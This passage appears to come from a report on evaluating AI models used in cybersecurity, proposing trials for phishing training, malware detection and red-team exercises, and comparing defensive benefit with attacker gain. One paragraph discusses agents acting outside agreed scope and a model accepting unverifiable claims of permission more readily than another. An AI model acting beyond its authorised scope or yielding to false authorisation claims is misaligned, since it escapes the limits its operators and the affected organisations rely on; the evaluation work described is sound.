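| Measure of defensive benefit | Failure and reporting rates in a later test | New real malware caught at a fixed false alarm rate | Attack steps that defenders notice, before and after fixes |
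| Measure of attacker gain | Minutes of work per target | What the user must still supply before it can do harm | Attacks that novices complete with and without it |

For phishing, a company could randomly assign staff to practise on emails from a template library or on model-written emails of similar difficulty, as rated by the NIST Phish Scale. Everyone would later get the same new email from a third source, so that neither group had an advantage. The researchers would compare how many people in each group fell for it, how many reported it and whether the first report came before the first click.

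Such a trial would have to be large. At UC San Diego Health, training of any kind lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8.3 per cent with one later test email, researchers would need about 4,500 people in each group. The difference between two sources of training emails is probably even smaller. Companies might have to pool their staff, or accept that the trial can only rule out a large benefit.

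Attackers' gain from phishing help is easier to measure. When Heiding's team wrote personalised emails by hand, they spent most of their time on research. A model that drafts an email for a whole department and leaves blanks for personal details should save almost none of that research time. If testers found that it saved more, the limits on the model would not be working.

For malware, researchers could build the same detector twice, once from existing samples alone and once with the model's contribution, which might be synthetic features or logs, or a draft rule. They would then test both versions on real malware that appeared later. The average result matters less than the result on difficult files, such as those in EMBER2024's challenge set. An improvement on those files would be useful if false alarms did not also rise.

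This test does not require the model to write working malware. If any of its output runs and does damage, testers should record a failure even if detection improves. For output that doesn't, testers can reasonably measure the danger by asking, as Scale AI does, what the user would still have to supply.

Red-team exercises such as TIBER tests already produce much of the data needed, since both sides report on each step of the attack. Suppose the defenders notice four of twelve steps, fix their alarms, and notice ten when the attack is repeated. Part of that gain may come from knowing what to look for, so a fair test would end with a round that uses different steps from the same attacker group. Researchers would also need to run the exercise with an older tool at a comparable organisation to find out how much of the improvement came from the model.

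Testers should also count the actions an agent takes outside the agreed scope. For a model such as GPT-6 Cyber, which is trained to respect those limits, this would let customers check how well the training worked. Testers should test claims of permission separately, by giving the model the same job with no claim, with an unsupported claim and with real authorisation recorded by the employer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This is worrying because the company offers Mythos 5.1 to red teams with looser safeguards.

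These tests take time, and models change quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the next version on 9 November. The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health ran for eight months, longer than the time between the first and last of those launches. Developers can repeat prompt tests at every release, but the slow trials would have to study the material rather than the model. Staff learn the same thing from a simulated email with twelve warning signs and a plausible story about an invoice, whichever version wrote it.
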